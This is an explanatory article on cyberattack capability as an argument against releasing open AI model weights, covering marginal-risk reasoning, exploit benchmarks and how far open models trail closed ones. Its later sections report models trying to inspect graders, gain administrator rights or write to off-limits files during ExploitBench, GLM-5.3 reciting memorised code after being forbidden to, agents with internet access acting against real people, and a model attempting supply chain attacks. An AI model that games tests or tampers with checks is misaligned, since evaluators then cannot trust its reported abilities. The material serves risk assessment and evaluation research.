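# Cyberattack capability as a reason to withhold open AI model weights, 2025–2026

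## Open-weight release and the two misuse arguments

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that people can use only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website. Developers, governments and researchers have debated since at least 2023 whether the most capable models should be open-weight. For most of that time, the main argument against it concerned biological weapons. A second argument, about cyberattacks, joined it in 2025 and 2026. Both start from the fact that nobody can take back published weights.

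### What publishing the weights does

A language model computes its output from an input using numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good, and it accounts for most of the expense. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. The resulting file was about 129 gigabytes and could run on two graphics processors rented at about $2 an hour each. Anyone who has the file can use the trained model without paying to train it. Many developers who publish their weights withhold the training data or the full code, so Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open-source".

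The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, examined the consequences of publishing model weights in a July 2024 report. According to its *Background* chapter, users can fine-tune a published model (train it further on their own data), shrink it to fit a smaller machine, or merge it with other models, all for far less than the cost of training a new one. They can run it on their own computers without sending the developer any data, so the developer can neither see what they do nor stop them. A hosting site may remove the file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. Meta tried to limit the first LLaMA to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within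 a week, according to Seger and colleagues. Developers also cannot enforce corrections, since users who prefer the old behaviour can keep the old version. The Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI accept these limits in their own guidance. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot withdraw one it has released.

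The properties that worry people are also the ones that make open weights useful. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own premises and keep its records there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, adds that an open-weight model gives users a base that no provider can alter or withdraw, and can be very cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), on security tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Some safety research requires the weights because researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model. Tse and colleagues also list adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, a wider spread of power over AI, and defence, since a security team can run an open-weight model on its own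 network to look for flaws.

The value of these benefits is harder to judge. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues generally favor openness, but in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) they found the economic benefits largely undocumented and doubted that open weights would do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers and providers of computing services.

### Vulnerability, zero-day, exploit, patch

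Suppose a dental practice lets patients look up their appointments on its website, and each appointment has its own web address ending in a number. The booking program checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the appointment is theirs, so a patient who changes 4071 to 4072 in the address bar can read about another patient's treatment. This flaw is a vulnerability. It is called a zero-day as long as the company that maintains the program doesn't know about it, because the company has had zero days to repair it. A short script that logs in as an ordinary patient, goes through every number and saves each page is an exploit. When the company finds out about the flaw, it sends out a patch, which adds the missing check.

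Two features of the story carry over to real software. Looking for the flaw is the same work whether someone wants to steal the records or protect them. A patch protects only the practices that install it, and it may put the others in more danger, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw.

### The biological argument before 2025

The older argument against open weights began from the idea that few people know how to make a biological weapon and that a language model could patiently teach others. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an MIT class in which students with no background in the life sciences spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers were alarmed by the guidance the students collected, but called the work a classroom exercise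 and not a rigorous experiment. Two of them then joined a study of published weights, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). In it, 17 people put openly malicious questions to Meta's original Llama 2 and to a version that other developers had fine-tuned, for about $200, to stop refusing. Meta's version almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. The researchers concluded that publishing a sufficiently knowledgeable model would give more people the means of mass killing, however well its developer had safeguarded it.

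The argument's weak point was that no sufficiently knowledgeable model existed yet. None of the 17 participants obtained all the information they would have needed, and the study compared one model with another, not with a search engine. Two studies from early 2024 did compare models with the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues reported that neither found that a model gave significantly more help. In its *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA took the same view of the models then available, and pointed out that somebody still has to produce the agent, which takes equipment and laboratory skill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had said in 2023 that the effect was probably small but might become real in two to three years. The argument was therefore a forecast, and the US government treated it as one when NTIA (2024) recommended that officials monitor open-weight models and not restrict them.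 The evidence on biology has grown since 2025, but it was still this limited when cyber capability began to rise.

Cyberattacks were on the same lists of dangers, usually one place below weapons. The summary by Seger and colleagues names biological and chemical weapons, then attacks on critical infrastructure. NTIA lists weapons first and the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities second. It expected attackers' largest near-term gain to come from phishing and similar deceptions, which trick people into handing over passwords and need no new exploit. That was a fair assessment of what models could do at the time. In May 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025), a paper entirely about the cyber danger of open weights, still described fully automated discovery of zero-days as "challenging".

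### Marginal risk

Almost any powerful tool can do harm, so the bare fact that a criminal could use an open-weight model settles nothing. Kapoor and colleagues proposed to ask about marginal risk instead: how much harm does a release add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools? If a model recites what is in an encyclopaedia, the answer is none. They broke the question into six steps:

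1. Say what the threat is and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of the harm happens already.
3. Describe the defences already in place.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven published studies against these steps and found six incomplete, including those by Gopal and colleagues on biology and Seger and colleagues on cyber.

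They also assessed automated vulnerability detection themselves and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail. Nobody had shown that a malicious user had succeeded with an open-weight model. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Closed models were also an imperfect baseline, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same from a security engineer as from an attacker, and a developer who monitors every request may still misjudge it.

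In their sixth step, the most important for the later debate, they wrote that the low rating assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Those who made the cyber argument in 2026 largely rejected these assumptions, while applying the same standard of judgement.

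Under this standard, each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a series of releases could each add little risk but together add a great deal. NTIA partly recognized this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also saw a worse problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release, when it is too late. This is one reason estimates of the added risk remain poor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones.

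### The cyber argument in five links

By August 2026 the news site Semafor had named cyber and biological capabilities in the same sentence as capabilities that open weights make available to bad actors.

1. AI models can find vulnerabilities and exploit them with little human help.
2. Open-weight models reach that level soon after closed models do.
3. Safeguards do not hold on published weights.
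4. Attackers gain more than defenders from a release, for a period that matters.
5. Withholding the weights would prevent this.

The argument fails if any one of its five links is false. If each link is 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Even if all five hold, they give only a reason to withhold the weights, which one has to balance against the benefits of release. Kapoor and colleagues said that their framework does not make that comparison.

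The capability part of the argument depends on how much help "little human help" allows. A model changes who can attack much more if it takes a novice from nothing to a working exploit than if it lets an expert work twice as fast. This part of the argument became much easier to believe in April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded.

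By most accounts, open-weight models match closed ones after a short lag. AISI put it at four to seven months in cyber, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives "only several months" for capabilities in general. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to find and patch flaws before the same ability is open to everyone. Half a year is plenty for a company that installs patches within a week, but it does little for a hospital with equipment that has never been updated.

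Monitoring, automatic filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access, which a developer gives up on release. Anyone with the weights can also often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. This supports the claim about safeguards, but marginal risk depends on how much worse off the world is than it would be with a closed model. That difference shrinks if the closed model's developer cannot tell legitimate users from attackers.

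The least certain part is whether release helps attackers more than defenders. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the offence-defence balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given domain. To judge how a publication affects this balance, Seger and colleagues use questions from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Openness has tended to favour defenders in software because flaws are usually easy to patch and automatic updates carry the patch to most machines. But Seger and colleagues also observe that those who build on other people's code more often than not fail to install updates. Defenders also have to close every hole, because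 an attacker needs only one. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right at different times, since defenders may win in the end but still lose badly in the months after a capable model comes out. This is why the fourth link refers to a period.

Withholding weights prevents harm only if attackers could not get the same help elsewhere, and they might get it from a closed model they have tricked, from stolen weights, or from another developer who publishes. NTIA accounts for this in its version of marginal risk, which counts only what a future model would add to the weights already in circulation. The *Singapore Consensus* goes further and calls the wide spread of open-weight models "inevitable". As more developers become able to match the closed frontier within months and willing to publish, the danger looks more pressing, but each developer achieves less by holding back. A developer acting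 alone may only delay the harm, though a delay has some value if defenders use it to patch. If withholding turns out not to work, defenders will still have to deal with the danger, with the weights already public.

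## How tests measure a model's ability to attack software

An attack on a computer system has several stages. The attacker finds a flaw, confirms it by making the program fail, uses the failure to take control of the program, and then spreads from that machine to the rest of the network. A model may be good at the first stage and very bad at the last, so researchers test the stages separately. In almost every test the model works as an agent. A simple control program gives it a task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results until the model succeeds or reaches a limit on turns, hours or tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write).

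### Finding a flaw and making the program crash

Several developers, including Anthropic, report results on CyberGym when they release a model. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 real flaws, all since repaired, from 188 open-source projects. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. In the main task, the model receives the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers run the input on the program before and after the patch, and count it only if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't. Human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report.

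The researchers can also vary how much help the model gets. At the hardest level they remove the description, so the model has to find a flaw by itself. At the easiest they add the patch, so the model works like an attacker studying a fix that many users haven't installed yet. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reproduced 3.5 per cent of the flaws without a description and about 9 per cent with one. The best result in the paper was 22 per cent, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300.

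CyberGym covers errors in how programs written in C and C++ use memory, because software can detect those automatically. It would not detect the missing check in the dental practice's booking program, since the program doesn't crash when one patient reads another's appointment.

The number of crashes is also a poor measure of the number of new flaws. During the tests, models wrote 759 inputs that crashed programs even after the repair, either by hitting another flaw or by getting past an incomplete patch. Only 35 of those inputs still worked on the newest versions of the programs. Wang and colleagues traced the causes, removed duplicates and were left with nine zero-days, which had been in the software for 969 days on average. (Their introduction gives ten, but only nine fits their total of 34.) The drop from 759 to nine exaggerates the gap between crashes and new flaws, because the programs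 were old and their maintainers had presumably fixed most of the other flaws since. A second experiment avoids that problem by running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on current versions of 431 projects, without any hints. The models caused 16 and 56 crashes, which the researchers checked by hand and traced to 25 distinct zero-days, or about one for every three crashes.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of CyberGym by an overlapping team, follows the same flaws through more stages. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether an agent can find a flaw, trigger it and then write the patch. It is one of the few tests that measure both defensive and offensive work.

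### Taking control of the program

Triggering a flaw takes little skill, since a fuzzer can do it. An attacker wants to make the program run instructions of their choice, and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets towards that goal. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google has spent years making V8 hard to exploit and offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws.

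The model receives the flawed version of V8 and the patch, and has 300 turns. The grading program checks for 16 achievements, called flags, grouped into five tiers. The table gives the number of flaws on which three closed models reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

| Tier | What the model has shown | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
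| 4 | Its input makes the flawed version misbehave | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| 3 | It can read or change memory inside V8's protective sandbox | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| 2 | It can learn about or change memory outside the sandbox | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| 1 | It redirects the program | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| 1 | It runs code of its own choosing | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The bottom tier means little, because the patch shows the model where the flaw is. The point at which scores drop sharply is more informative. Most models on sale in the spring of 2026 could break V8 but could not escape the sandbox, while Mythos Preview usually reached the top tier once it had escaped. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley let it use OpenAI's agent software instead of theirs. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study using the same benchmark, reports the two highest tiers separately because so many models stop just below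 them.

Lee and Brumley test only the exploit itself. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, and it attacks a known version of V8 running without the rest of the browser. It also doesn't have to hide from security software, keep its access to the machine or cope with a version it has never seen. They warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. Its 898 tasks comprise 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. It has one attempt, lasting up to two hours, to run code with privileges it should not have, and proves success by reading a secret it could not otherwise reach. An AI judge then checks the record of the run to see whether the model used its assigned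 flaw.

This last check lowers the scores considerably. Mythos Preview read the secret 226 times, but only 157 of these counted, because in the other 69 it had broken in through a different flaw. GPT-5.5 read it 210 times and got credit for 120. The rule is useful for measuring how dangerous a particular flaw is. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw they used, so the official scores understate what the models could do to these programs. They overstate it in another respect, because the researchers had turned off the standard defences. With the defences on, Mythos Preview could repeat 45 of its 157 exploits and GPT-5.5 could repeat 21 of its 120.

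Both benchmarks include flaws in V8, but the same model scored very differently on them. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44 per cent) in ExploitBench and 17 of 185 (9 per cent) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplies the patch and counts the best of three runs. ExploitGym allows one run, includes flaws that may be impossible to exploit, and turns defences on only for tasks the model has already solved without them. A single success rate for exploiting browser flaws would therefore be meaningless without the test conditions.

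### Puzzles graded by difficulty

Security specialists train and compete in capture-the-flag contests, in which an organiser hides secret text in a deliberately flawed system and contestants try to read it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, made a benchmark called CTF-Archive from 285 difficult challenges on a platform developed at Arizona State University. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model's score is the share of challenges it solves within a limit of about a million tokens, where tokens it reads count much less than tokens it writes. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 65.6 per cent.

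AISI sorts its own short exercises by the experience a person would need to solve them. To compare models over several years, it uses 70 of them: 18 that someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could usually solve, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with up to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacks on websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI gives each model five attempts per exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each.

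Grading by experience makes the results easy to explain to ministers, but it has drawbacks. There are only eight expert exercises, so solving one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. Each puzzle also has a solution by design, and a model that works on that assumption doesn't have to decide whether to keep looking, a decision that takes up much of a real attacker's time.

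### Attacking a whole network

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills in a single attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, using up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A run that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

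AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks. The average is hard to interpret because the steps come in sequence, so a model that can't complete one step can't reach the later ones. AISI says a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The number of complete attacks exaggerates small improvements. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95 per cent of the time and cannot retry would finish 0.95³², or 19 per cent, of its attacks. At 98 per cent a step, it would finish 52 per cent. Real models can retry and real steps differ in difficulty, but a sudden rise in completed attacks need not mean an equally sudden improvement in the model.

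The more serious objection is that nobody defends this network. A model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, no security team will remove it, and the designers built in a route to the goal. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test from July 2026, concludes that a model which finishes the range can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has got it inside the network. Many real organisations fit that description, but a bank with staff monitoring its network overnight does not.

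### One scale from many tests

Not every model takes every test, and new tests keep replacing old ones. To compare models over time anyway, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that works out the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of exam results. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

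p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

If ability θ equals difficulty δ, the probability is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of results. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). Raising ability by a given amount therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that an increase of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings.

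If a model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, its odds of solving each one are 1 to 1. A model 400 points below it has odds of 1 to 10, so it solves about one task in eleven, or 9 per cent.

The gap in test scores is smaller when tasks vary in difficulty. If the stronger model solves 90 per cent of the easy half of a test and 10 per cent of the hard half, it again averages 50 per cent. The model 400 points below it solves 47 per cent of the easy half and 1 per cent of the hard half, and averages 24 per cent. Converting a gap in points into a difference in test scores therefore requires knowing the mix of easy and hard tasks.

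The formula also represents a model's ability as a single number, an assumption that does not fit CAISI's results for the two leading models of the spring very well. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on CTF-Archive, but on ExploitBench Mythos Preview captured 57 per cent of the available flags and GPT-5.5 captured 41 per cent. A single score hides the difference between skill at solving puzzles and skill at writing exploits. The score is also less certain when a model has taken only one of the tests. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 had the widest margin of error of any model because its score came from ExploitBench alone.

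### The jump of April 2026 and the models since

Before April 2026, no model had finished "The Last Ones", a simulated attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, averaged 22 and finished the attack in three of ten attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, in two of ten attempts according to gentic.news and three according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

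In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had previously finished "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of progress by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about 37 per cent of such comparisons. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" are better evidence.

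Larger tests confirm the jump. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of the assigned flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 157, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exploited 54 and its successor 120. In ExploitBench's main test, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws, while none of the eight models then on general sale did so on any. UK AISI and CAISI found that by July the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps on "The Last Ones" and ran their own code on 20 of the 41 V8 flaws. By then, four closed models that anyone could buy had finished the range.

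By the autumn some of these tests were no longer useful for measuring the best models. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 100 per cent on the public version of ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. When a model solves every task, the item response formula gives no finite estimate of its ability, because a higher estimate always fits the results slightly better. The result shows only that the model's ability is above the range the test can measure. The model may have done worse on the rebuilt version because the new flaws are harder, or because it had learned from what people had published about the old ones. The scores of 100 and 39 per cent aren't enough to establish which.

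Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, uses FrontierCyber, a benchmark in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored between 14 and 17 per cent on all three. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels evidently don't reliably match how difficult the challenges are for models.

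AISI built harder ranges in response to the spring models' success. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault. The quickest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

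The result removes one objection to the older range, since the models found ways in that nobody had planted. The objection about defenders still stands. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. The mistake probably doesn't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but nobody can say how much it contributed.

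Developers use such results to decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many important, well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold. A few months earlier, GPT-5.5 was the only model on general sale to escape V8's sandbox in the main ExploitBench test, and it did so on two of the 41 flaws.

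### Allowances, remembered answers and cheating

A model's score depends on how long testers let it work. GPT-5.5 was still working when ExploitGym's two-hour limit ran out in 36 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview in 24 per cent. The researchers then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours. Opus 4.6 found almost all its exploits in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept finding more and had not levelled off by the end. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens creates the same problem. Shah reports that AISI considers it low, especially for recent models, because they benefit most from a larger limit. A fixed limit therefore makes strong and weak models look closer in ability than they are. Lee and Brumley count turns instead, so that slow or expensive models are not disadvantaged, but the cost then varies widely. An average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and under $1 with the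 cheapest model.

Testers usually switch off a closed model's outer safeguards, such as the filters that block suspicious requests. This is the right way to measure ability, but the scores then apply to a version of the model that ordinary customers can't buy. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym task, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters stopped it before its first command.

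AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, because real attackers have it. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents had used this access to act against real people, and it suspended its riskiest tests. It has since resumed most of its work with live monitoring and tighter limits on access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Models tested since then may have had fewer tools than those tested in the spring.

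Repeating a benchmark does not always give the same score. CAISI's score for the open-weight GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench was 21.4 per cent in one report from July 2026 and 24 per cent in another. This difference hardly matters when comparing GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, but it would matter when comparing two models a few points apart.

Contamination is harder to deal with. Models train on public text that includes the source code of open-source projects and articles about their flaws, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Wang and colleagues compared CyberGym results for flaws made public before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference. But GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, and with only eight successes among the 142 later flaws, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Lee and Brumley rely on their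 grading program, which changes the arrangement of memory between rounds so that a copied exploit with fixed addresses fails. It rejected 429 such submissions. Models could still use techniques they had read about, as human experts do.

Some models also looked for ways around the ExploitBench task. In 19 cases they tried to inspect the grading program or gain administrator rights, and in two they tried to write to off-limits files. All of these attempts failed, but they show why testers need to secure the test against the models being tested.

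The most direct evidence that models use remembered answers in these tests comes from Irregular's work on the open-weight GLM-5.3, published in October 2026. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes three exercises. In one, Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, much as an attacker compares a program before and after a patch. A review of the transcripts found that the model had used remembered code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, sometimes as the first clue and sometimes only as confirmation. No rule forbade this, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, because the code is already in the model's weights.

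In another exercise, Irregular did forbid the model to write out code from memory. The model did so anyway, repeatedly and word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. This was cheating, but a grader who checked only the answers would have counted it as success.

The third exercise tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out simulated attacks. The model refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own scripts. Irregular called this the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. The finding about remembered code comes from the other exercises, so it casts doubt on how well the model finds flaws but not on the three completed attacks.

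## How far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability

GLM-5.3 performed better than any other open-weight model Irregular had tested but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Researchers usually state this gap in months, because defenders can use that time to patch. Estimates for cyber capability range from four to ten months. Open-weight models caught up somewhat between 2025 and mid-2026, but much of the variation in estimates comes from differences in how researchers measure the gap.

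### Computing a lag

To compute a lag, take an open-weight model's score on some test and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. Then subtract the closed model's release date from the open one's. In symbols, let C(t) be the best score of any closed model released by day t. An open-weight model that scores s and comes out on day r has a lag of

r − (the earliest t for which C(t) ≥ s).

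*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the main open-weight releases since 2024 trailed closed models, using the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general capability index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model, had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

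The lag is therefore smallest at release, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. If a release was 64 days behind and the next advance came 90 days later, the average lag in between would be 64 + 45 = 109 days.

Once a closed model can do something dangerous, defenders need to know how long it will be until an open-weight model can do it too. Nobody knows until the open-weight model arrives, so people use past gaps as a guide. *How far behind are open models?*, an online essay about these calculations, discusses which date to assign to each gap. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, and that gap could be dated to the release of either model. When progress is speeding up or slowing down, the choice of date changes the trend in the gaps.

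The essay also describes a bias that makes open models' lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score often did so partly by luck. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models have more chances to pass early by luck.

### Which test, how many tokens, which date

CAISI rated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, level with February's Opus 4.6 in cyber and with December 2025's GPT-5.2 overall, so it was about four months behind in cyber and six months behind in general capability. The summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show the opposite pattern, with an average general lag of four months for early 2026 and a cyber lag of six to seven months for the autumn. A general lag is evidently a poor estimate of a cyber lag, since it can be longer or shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag comes from a general index, so it doesn't establish how long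 defenders had before an open-weight model matched Fable 5.1 at attacking software.

Whether a developer could have seen the test also matters. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3 per cent and Mythos Preview at 89.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 80.1. PortBench may be harder, which would widen the gap. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a test of its own that nobody could have trained on, while Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7 in coding. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which supply most of the recent cyber scores, are both public, so developers could have seen them.

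The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can affect its measured capability more than the choice of model does. Lyptus Research, a group that measures hacking ability, rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks that would take an expert 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The larger allowance increased task length 3.4 times, or 1.76 doublings, which is equal to 1.76 × 5.7 = 10 months of progress. A tester who gave the larger allowance only to the closed model could therefore find a ten-month lag between two equally good models. Lyptus estimated that open-weight models actually lag closed ones by about 5.7 months, the same as the doubling time, so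 on its trend they could complete tasks half as long.

AISI avoided this problem by giving open and closed models the same token limit. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. Scores rise with the token limit, but the lag need not change much if every model gets the same limit.

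The choice of dates has a smaller effect on the measured gap. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. For the argument about open weights, the gap should end when the weights are released, because until then the developer can still monitor users and turn them away. The starting date is harder to choose. Mythos Preview went to selected organisations in April, which gave some defenders a head start, but most could not use it. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

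### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 using two older cyber tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench, whose results still count towards its common scale of ability. Britain's AISI has clearer evidence of the lag. It tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025 and found them six to ten months behind the leading closed models, but it did not publish that work at the time.

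In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of the gap, four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. At every level of difficulty in the 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, so AISI matched it with Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at cyber even when new. By the usual calculation, V4-Pro was at least seven months behind on this test, so AISI's range is generous to it. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks.

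AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from before the jump but was far behind GPT-5.5. In CAISI's tests the same month, it solved 39.3 per cent of CTF-Archive, compared with 70.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4-Pro's score at 32 per cent from a subset of the challenges.

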